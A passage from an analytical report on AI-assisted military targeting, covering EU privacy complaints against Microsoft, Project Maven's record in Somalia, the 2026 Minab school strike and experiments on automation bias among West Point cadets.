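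The legal route has been slower. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint asked the regulator to investigate the processing of Israeli military and government data and halt any that was unlawful. The complaint covers the intercepted calls and a permit system that the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* calls Al Minasseq. The council represents people including Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft’s work for IDF*. The regulator said the complaint was "currently under assessment" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

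A year later, the regulator was still waiting for Microsoft to answer its questions about the permit system, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* (7 December 2026). That day, two campaign groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, filed a separate complaint about the permit app with the Dutch regulator. They say the app requires some permit holders to prove they have returned to the West Bank with a selfie that records their location. The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with national privacy rules, and Microsoft says it will answer regulators' questions. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its annual global turnover for some violations, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026).

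These complaints can get further than one against an army because the GDPR covers companies established in the EU, even when the people in the data live elsewhere. The national security exclusion is meant to leave member states in charge of their own security, and it is far from clear that it protects a company storing data for a foreign army. But the duty to keep data accurate rests mainly on whoever decides what the data are for, here the Israeli military, and a foreign army does not come under the GDPR merely by hiring a European supplier. The regulators might stop Microsoft from storing the data, but they probably could not make the Israeli military correct a target file.

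Microsoft used its terms of service to cut off an Israeli military unit's access to storage and AI services fifty days after the *Guardian*'s first report. The law had not ended that access, and Microsoft did not have to settle whether the GDPR applied or whether the surveillance was lawful in war. The cutoff may have had little effect on the archive. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the complaint alleges that a transfer of data began the day after the *Guardian*'s report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted.

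Enforcement also depended on leaks. Smith said that Microsoft never looked at the ministry's content, because it protects its customers' privacy, and that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access. Because of this commitment to privacy, Microsoft had not seen that the ministry was storing other people's calls. Other suppliers may not act even when asked. EFF, an American digital-rights group, says that neither Google nor Amazon substantively answered its questions about how they were meeting their human rights promises.

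The term that Microsoft enforced prohibits mass surveillance of civilians. It does not require customers to keep records accurate or to let reviewers trace them, so an army could comply with it and still approve targets using a score that nobody can check. The Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had no contract with Microsoft, and its terms gave them no way to find out what the military had recorded about them.

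## Project Maven: speed, staffing and civilian harm in Somalia

Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, began by identifying vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage. Those identifications are easier to check than the scores Lavender reportedly gave people based on records of their calls and movements. American officials talk openly about how much faster Maven makes targeting and how few people it needs, but they have said much less about whether it makes strikes safer for civilians. A study of Somalia published in November 2026 tries to judge that from outside.

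### What the programme does

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the American military had more cameras than people to watch the footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone looking at the footage. Maven's image-recognition models scan such footage and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label.

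The Maven Smart System is a separate product from Maven's original tool. It is run on a platform from Palantir, a data-analysis company that became the programme's main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018 over employee protests. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains that the original tool analyses imagery, while Palantir's platform draws on every kind of source. The platform puts Maven's detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. A user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Since late 2024 the platform has also included a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can use it to generate lists of targets by type and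 rank them.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. A planner who can see where civilians are while choosing a weapon can take precautions more easily than one who has to ask another office. But each of the old handovers gave another person a chance to notice something odd.

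### Claims about speed and staff

The best-known figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), in which Georgetown University researcher Emelia Probasco studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image recognition, repeated the figure in his keynote at the 2025 GEOINT Symposium.

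| Claim | Who made it, and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | Probasco, August 2024; Whitworth, May 2025 | Exercises |
| 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target | Probasco and Whitworth, describing what army leaders hope for | A goal |
| Hours cut to minutes between detecting a target and engaging it | Whitworth, May 2025 | One unit's cell in an exercise |
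| Targeting ten times faster with image recognition, and five times faster again with language models | An unnamed agency official, quoted by CSIS in 2026 | The official's statement |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what was possible before | CSIS, 2026 | Wartime operations |

The hourly figure is easy to misread as something Maven can already do, which is how Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) presents it. If a cell of 20 people ever reached that rate, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

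The staffing figure compares a cell in an exercise with one in a real invasion two decades earlier, so it doesn't show that software replaced 1,980 people. The exercises end with live fire at practice targets, where there are no families at home and no phones borrowed by relatives. They therefore test how quickly a cell can work much better than whether it would recognise a civilian. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project by the efficiency of targeting, and the comparison doesn't include the share of wrong targets for either cell.

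Whitworth told his audience that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best way to judge the year was to measure "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their detections. His agency had also begun to accredit models for reliability, and had approved two. CSIS says that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, because users can validate the software's labels. But their ability to check the labels doesn't show how often or how carefully they do so.

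### More review or more targets

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said in 2026 that before such tools existed, people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, the software could give people much more time for judgement.

Suppose a cell has 100 working hours to examine ten targets. Each target gets ten hours, with 18 minutes spent on analysis and the rest on collecting information. New software then cuts collection to 42 minutes per target. The cell could keep to ten targets and analyse each for more than nine hours. It could examine 50 targets and analyse each for 78 minutes, over four times as long as before. Or it could examine 100 targets and analyse each for the same 18 minutes.

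The software is the same in all three cases, and the commander chooses between them. The last choice increases output tenfold with no extra thought about any target. If the error rate stays at one in ten, the cell also approves ten times as many wrong targets.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that army leaders want to use much of the time saved to make more decisions. They have a military reason for this, since a missile launcher may move within minutes. Decisions to dismiss a target also count towards the goal. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) accept that speed and scale might bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages. They also warn that calling the software "support" means assuming it helps the person using it, which it does not always do.

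### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces, who had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for over a decade. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the date from the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

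Namir Shabibi's investigation for Airwars, published jointly with The Intercept, uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's version, and the last row is derived from them.

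| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes, minimum | 39 | 52 |

The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It doesn't claim that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

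Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike, but the evidence that the risk rose is thin. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. Even if the risk had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

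### Looser rules and uncertain counts

Nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that American forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of al-Shabaab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat. Other agencies vetted fewer strikes, as The Intercept (2019) reported, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. Donald Bolduc, then the general in charge of American special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". These changes could have led to more and riskier strikes even without any software.

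The timing also suggests that the looser rules explain the surge in strikes. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the US military, cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definitions, roughly 45 of the 64 "before" strikes took place in 2017, so the surge began before Maven arrived. The "before" period combines about 16 months under strict rules with eight under loose ones. Comparing only those eight months with the period after Maven would be fairer, but they contain too few strikes to detect anything except a very large effect.

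A strike in April 2018 shows how weak the human checks could be. It killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. The Intercept (2025) found that American forces carried it out under the loosened rules. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but found that the strike followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes an analyst who worked in a strike cell in Somalia that year as saying there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". It is not publicly known whether Maven played any part in this attack, but if the analyst is right, Maven's detections went to people who were already checking very little.

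Early Maven may not have influenced many strikes. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, where their training footage came from. But if they still missed most of what was there, they can't have found many targets, which weakens both the suspicion that Maven caused deaths and the claim that it saved lives.

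The counts are uncertain too. The official US record for a single year was then 63 strikes, set in 2019 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*). Two such years would make 126, so the 153 strikes in Airwars' later period probably include some that the military never acknowledged. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The study's minimum for just four years is higher than the bottom of that range, at 104, presumably because it includes strikes whose attribution is less certain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so recording practices may have changed partway through the second period.

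US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, says in the *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* that its civilian casualty counts differ from those of outside groups because it uses classified intelligence and does not count civilians who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Looser targeting rules can also affect its count, because a force that accepts weaker evidence that a man is a fighter may accept it again when it counts the dead.

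None of this rules out a benefit from Maven. If the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike, and Maven had cut them by a third, the rate would still have risen by a third, about what Airwars recorded. But the study is evidence against any claim that Maven's benefits outweighed everything else that changed.

### Which strikes used Maven?

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it and may not always know. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used image recognition to find threats. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian in the strikes and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars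 identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

When Airwars asked about the software, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used AI at any point in the targeting, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Without a record of which strikes used the software, the military can't learn from its own strikes whether the software helps.

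Outsiders now have less information about strikes in Somalia as well. Africa Command carried out 124 strikes there in 2025 and at least 104 more by 1 December 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one earlier strike is unusually clear. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press.

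Shabibi writes that, according to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The software had correctly detected a vehicle. It might have been carrying fighters to the compound, in which case the detection could have saved American lives. But a detection doesn't show who is inside a vehicle or where they are going, so someone had to find that out or decide there was no time to. If Maven had also missed the vehicle, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

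The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Those results might have shown how long the commander watched the vehicle before calling in the helicopters, and why he thought it was a threat.

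## The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died there, most of them children. American target records listed the building as part of a naval base, but it had been a school for about ten years. The building had stood in the same place for years, whereas the American commander at Barisha had to judge a moving vehicle at night.

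### A school with a military label

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets, and its own building once belonged to that base. *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein's legal analysis in Just Security, uses satellite images and press reports to trace how the building was separated from the base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

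The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central Command, still classified the building as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification to produce the strike coordinates without checking it against current images or intelligence.

According to The Decoder, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

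The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. The conversion was complete by 2016, so images from 2019 would already have shown the fence and the sports field. If those dates are right, old imagery can't fully explain the strike. Somebody must have mistaken a school for part of a base, or trusted the label without looking closely at the picture.

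### The morning of the strike

American officials say air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). Staff at the school started sending the children home and phoning their parents. According to Airwars (2026), many bereaved parents say the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice of the closure.

Accounts of the strike differ. The provincial governor put it at 10.45, while Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, put the first missile at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry counted three hits. Orenstein, who also counts three, thinks investigators must find out whether anyone reassessed the attack after the first missile, because by then staff had moved surviving children into a prayer room. If Zakeri's timing is right, there was no time to reassess, and the duty to cancel or suspend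 an attack could have helped only before the first missile landed.

The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in this war is known to have. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons had hit the area, and that no guidance or propulsion failure had sent them off course.

Counts of the dead rose quickly at first and later fell. Airwars, which has since named the victims individually, collected most of the figures below. The highest comes from Iranian state media, quoted in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

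| Date of count | Who counted | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 1 March | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168, and later at least 175 |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 students |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children |

The prosecutor's figure of 156 replaced an official count of 168. Iran had no propaganda reason to lower the number, which makes the revision more credible, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the people on the prosecutor's list. The list includes a six-month-old foetus, 26 teachers and seven parents, some of whom had probably come to collect their children. It also includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although much of the coverage calls the building a girls' school. The boys' classrooms were on the ground floor, with the girls'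 classrooms above.

### Accounts of what went wrong

President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, according to the Reuters report *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Geo News, 2026). That month, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the Pentagon's investigation as in its final stages. The Pentagon had not published it by late September.

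The third stage of the military's usual battle damage assessment may not have begun. Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in July that the first two stages, finished within a week of the strike, pointed to American responsibility, but that military leaders had held off for months on ordering the third. In that stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened. They typically come from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose own classification of the building was wrong. That error is a good reason to include outsiders as well, but the review should still go ahead.

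Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes from officials who talked to reporters, mostly anonymously. The New York Times (2026) and the *Washington Post* published early accounts on 11 March. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. In July CNN reported on warnings that commanders had received, and *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, in Pearls and Irritations, recounts CNN's findings. In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration.

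| Date in 2026 | Account | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times, on the preliminary inquiry | Outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken strike |
| 11 March | Washington Post | The school was on a target list, possibly mistaken for a military site |
| 18 March | Albergotti | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school; AI was not to blame |
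| 7 July | CNN, as told by Pearls and Irritations | Senior officers learned that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but the targets still went on the strike list |
| September | Bloomberg, as told by Erfan | Flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |

A record was wrong, and analysts didn't correct it. Commanders went ahead despite a warning about old intelligence, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who might have objected. The accounts seem to conflict only over AI's role.

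### How much AI had to do with it

Albergotti's sources attribute the mistake to work that people did long before the war. The base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance. The United States has compiled its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would commonly ask for a computer-vision check, in which software compares new images with old ones. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

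Bloomberg's account can also be true. People may have created the wrong record, and others may then have trusted Maven to supply current information or do checks that analysts once did by hand. According to Erfan, the review blamed reliance on an AI system to do work that used to take analysts hours. His headline goes further than his summary, which lists AI as one of four causes.

Orenstein had raised a similar possibility in March, while noting that officials thought AI was unlikely to be the source of the error. If Maven imported the agency's old classifications without checking them, it may have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a target on a modern map, next to live radar tracks and recommended weapons, could easily assume that everything on the map is equally up to date. According to Lawfare, too, poor data fed into a target-selection system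 probably led to the strike. None of these writers has shown what was on the officers' screens that day, though the Pentagon presumably could.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than a human-led process and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. This is a fair point about what software could do, but Maven was in wide use on the first day, with a language model built in, and the school still stayed on the list. Test results also give reason for caution. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. However, those figures are two years old and measure object recognition, which is a different task from reading a business directory.

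### Fewer people to object

Before the war, the Pentagon had cut much of the staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon had also scrapped a database of civilian harm and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reported cuts of up to 90 per cent across the oversight offices.

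Human Rights Watch says that under the practice these staff had helped to build, American forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources, on teams who advised about a target's civilian surroundings, and on confirmation that the target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. Such an advisory team would have had reason to check what stood next to a naval base. Lawfare suggests that investigators consider whether dismantling this system helped make the attack possible, and whether the military had kept its "no-strike" lists of protected sites up to date.

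The cuts can't explain the original error. The building had been a school for about nine years before they began, and the 2019 note went unread when the offices were larger or did not yet exist. The cuts could explain why nobody caught the error in the last months before the strike. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have helped avoid civilian casualties in Iran, but they thought the programme could have made a difference.

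### Which checks were feasible?

Orenstein argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires at least reasonably current data. The definition of a military objective supports this view, since it depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", and a classification from before 2016 does not describe the circumstances of 2026.

Several checks would probably have been enough to prevent the strike. An analyst could have searched for the site online, or compared a recent satellite image with an old one and asked why a naval building had a painted playground and its own entrances. A database manager could have connected the tool that held the 2019 note to the target list. After the warnings that CNN describes, a commander could have held back the fixed sites that nobody had looked at for years. None of these steps would have required a drone over Minab or put an American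 at risk.

Accounts differ on how obvious the school was. Albergotti's sources call the changes in the imagery subtle, and say that reviewers with outdated information and no older picture for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the label. Orenstein regards the bright walls and the sports field as strong signs of a school. These descriptions may both be accurate, because someone who wonders whether the building is a school can see that it is, but a reviewer checking a list of known naval buildings expects a walled compound there and sees one. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also strengthens the case for a check that starts from a different source, such as a map search, and doesn't depend on a reviewer becoming suspicious.

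The strongest defence is the scale of the campaign. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and no staff could have investigated each of them afresh that day. But analysts can do most of the work on a fixed target in advance. If checking a site for signs of civilian use takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about twelve and a half weeks for one analyst. Doing it all in the last 24 hours would take 21 people working without a break. The full target list must be much longer than 1,000, so the real task was larger, but planners could have started with the sites they meant to hit first.

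The American joint targeting manual already required officers to use current data, review every kind of intelligence source, and validate any inherited code. Military lawyers also review targets at each level of command, but Orenstein points out that a lawyer who read the same outdated classification would not have found the error. Additional reviewers provide little extra verification if they all rely on the same database entry. The United States made a similar mistake long before Maven, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map.

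Attackers must take precautions whether or not the defender has met its own duty to keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. Iran may have neglected that duty, and the editor who introduced Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, noted that the incident raises questions about why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. A neighbouring base might excuse damage to a school from a missile aimed at the base, but here the evidence suggests that the missiles were aimed at the school.

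Some lawyers think the critics moved too fast. A response letter in Just Security objects that an earlier open letter found a likely violation without considering the operational context or the reasons for the target. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants straight after an attack. This caution is sound for questions of proportionality, because outsiders rarely know what the attacker hoped to gain, but it is less persuasive about verification. An urgent reason for hitting the building that morning might have made a check impracticable, but no official has offered one, and the Pentagon has not released the records that contain the missing context.

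### A human decision about an old building

By all accounts there was a human in the loop for this strike. Probably several people approved it, and nobody has suggested that software fired a missile by itself. The officers may also have thought carefully, and each step may look reasonable in the file. They could have weighed what destroying a naval building would achieve, picked an accurate weapon and estimated few civilian deaths, since anyone who believed the target was a military facility had no reason to expect a hundred children inside.

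But they judged the building as it had been before 2016. The law requires a judgement about the building as it is at the time of the strike, so this kind of decision does not satisfy Article 57 on either reading. On the ICRC's reading, they judged the wrong context, and on Jensen's, nobody had completed the part of the analysis about what the building was.

The officer who approved the strike may still have done nothing wrong. No commander can personally check every entry in an intelligence database, and the American position allows for a reasonable, good-faith mistake about a target. Relying on the database was reasonable if the officer had grounds to think that someone kept it current. Much therefore depends on whether the officer could see when an analyst had last verified the entry, and no public account settles this. An entry that read "military, last verified in 2013" would give a careful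 officer a reason for doubt, but if it read only "military", it would give none and the rule on doubt would not apply.

The warnings reported by CNN weaken this excuse for anyone who received them. An officer who has learned that the intelligence is years old and needs vetting again can no longer assume that someone else has kept it current. If CNN's account is right, the failure was partly one of judgement by officers senior to the person at the screen. They knew enough to stop and check, presumably had the authority to do so, and went ahead.

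### Violation or war crime?

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that a strike can break the law without being a crime. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined only the evidence for a violation in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. They addressed American accountability the next day in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

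Orenstein found two likely violations. The first was the attack on a civilian object, subject to the American allowance for reasonable mistakes. The second was the failure to verify the target, which breaks Article 57 whatever the attackers believed. On the facts known in March, he did not expect either to support a war crimes prosecution. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough. He thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it. That offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who left the record unchanged could not be charged with it.

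The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from an attack on the compound next door. They found no evidence that the school was in military use. They considered the failure to update the database and confirm the target worse than negligence. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Geo News, that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

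The mission seems to reason that even a precisely aimed missile is indiscriminate if the attacker hasn't confirmed that the target is military. Its finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported, neither disputed that the building was a school.

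Orenstein and the mission disagree about what people knew and whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, is closer to the mission's position. Its *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failed precautions are not a war crime in themselves, but that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness.

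Orenstein doubted that commanders were responsible unless there was evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN's July report comes close to that, but the warning it describes was about target intelligence in general. Suppose a target list has 1,000 old entries, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A commander who knows this can expect about ten wrong targets and be nearly certain of at least one. Whether that amounts to awareness of a substantial risk depends on whether a court considers the 1 per cent risk for a particular building or the risk across the whole list. Considering the whole list seems fairer where the commander approved it as a whole and could have had it checked.

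### What Central Command changed

The United States has never formally accepted responsibility for the strike, though Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. US procedures have changed, however. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which recounts a September Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System.

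The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help an analyst work out whether a building is military or civilian, but people still decide whether to attack. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence, of the kind that might have revealed the school's online presence, and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

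These changes are some evidence that AI can support precaution. The military responded to a verification failure by using more AI to verify, which suggests that the people closest to the failure thought software could have caught it. They are probably right, because software can compare thousands of labels with recent images and public listings every week, a tedious job that people put off for years.

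The software could also show reviewers where to spend their time. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with 50 of the 990 correct ones. At an hour per target, reviewers would need 59 hours to check the flagged targets, instead of 1,000 hours to check them all. The danger is that the tenth wrong target would look safer than before because the software had passed it. These numbers are invented. Central Command has published no real ones, so outsiders can't tell how many wrong targets the new checks find or miss.

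Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so when it flags a building, someone still has to change the record or take the target off the list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will cause more deadly errors. At Minab, an analyst had flagged the school seven years before the strike, but the record stayed the same.

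## Experiments on whether people correct wrong machine advice

Armed forces have published almost nothing about how often their reviewers stop a wrong target. Experiments can measure how often people reject wrong advice, because the experimenters know in advance which advice is wrong. In the experiments so far, most people gave up their first judgement when a machine contradicted it and they could not check its advice. People who could check kept their judgement much more often, and soldiers were harder to mislead than civilians on the one task that both attempted. But no experiment has reproduced the situation that the Israeli officer B. described, with a long queue, a system that was usually right and superiors who wanted more targets.

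### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance by approving a strike on a school that the software had not flagged. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a civilian because the software listed him as a militant.

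Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement. It can also lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

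Agreeing with a machine does not by itself show bias. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, an officer who accepts 99 of its proposals may be doing well or may not be looking at all. Only the officer's response to the wrong proposal shows which. A useful experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and give people some chance of noticing the error.

### West Point cadets and the public

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed such a task for a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. They found that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

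In May 2025 they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part; 236 did. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

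Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In the five easier rounds, all three features were visible, so a careful participant could always find the right answer. In the harder rounds, a feature might be completely hidden.

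The participant gave a first answer and then received advice, except in some control rounds. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
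| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. By that measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the public. The estimate for the cadets is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

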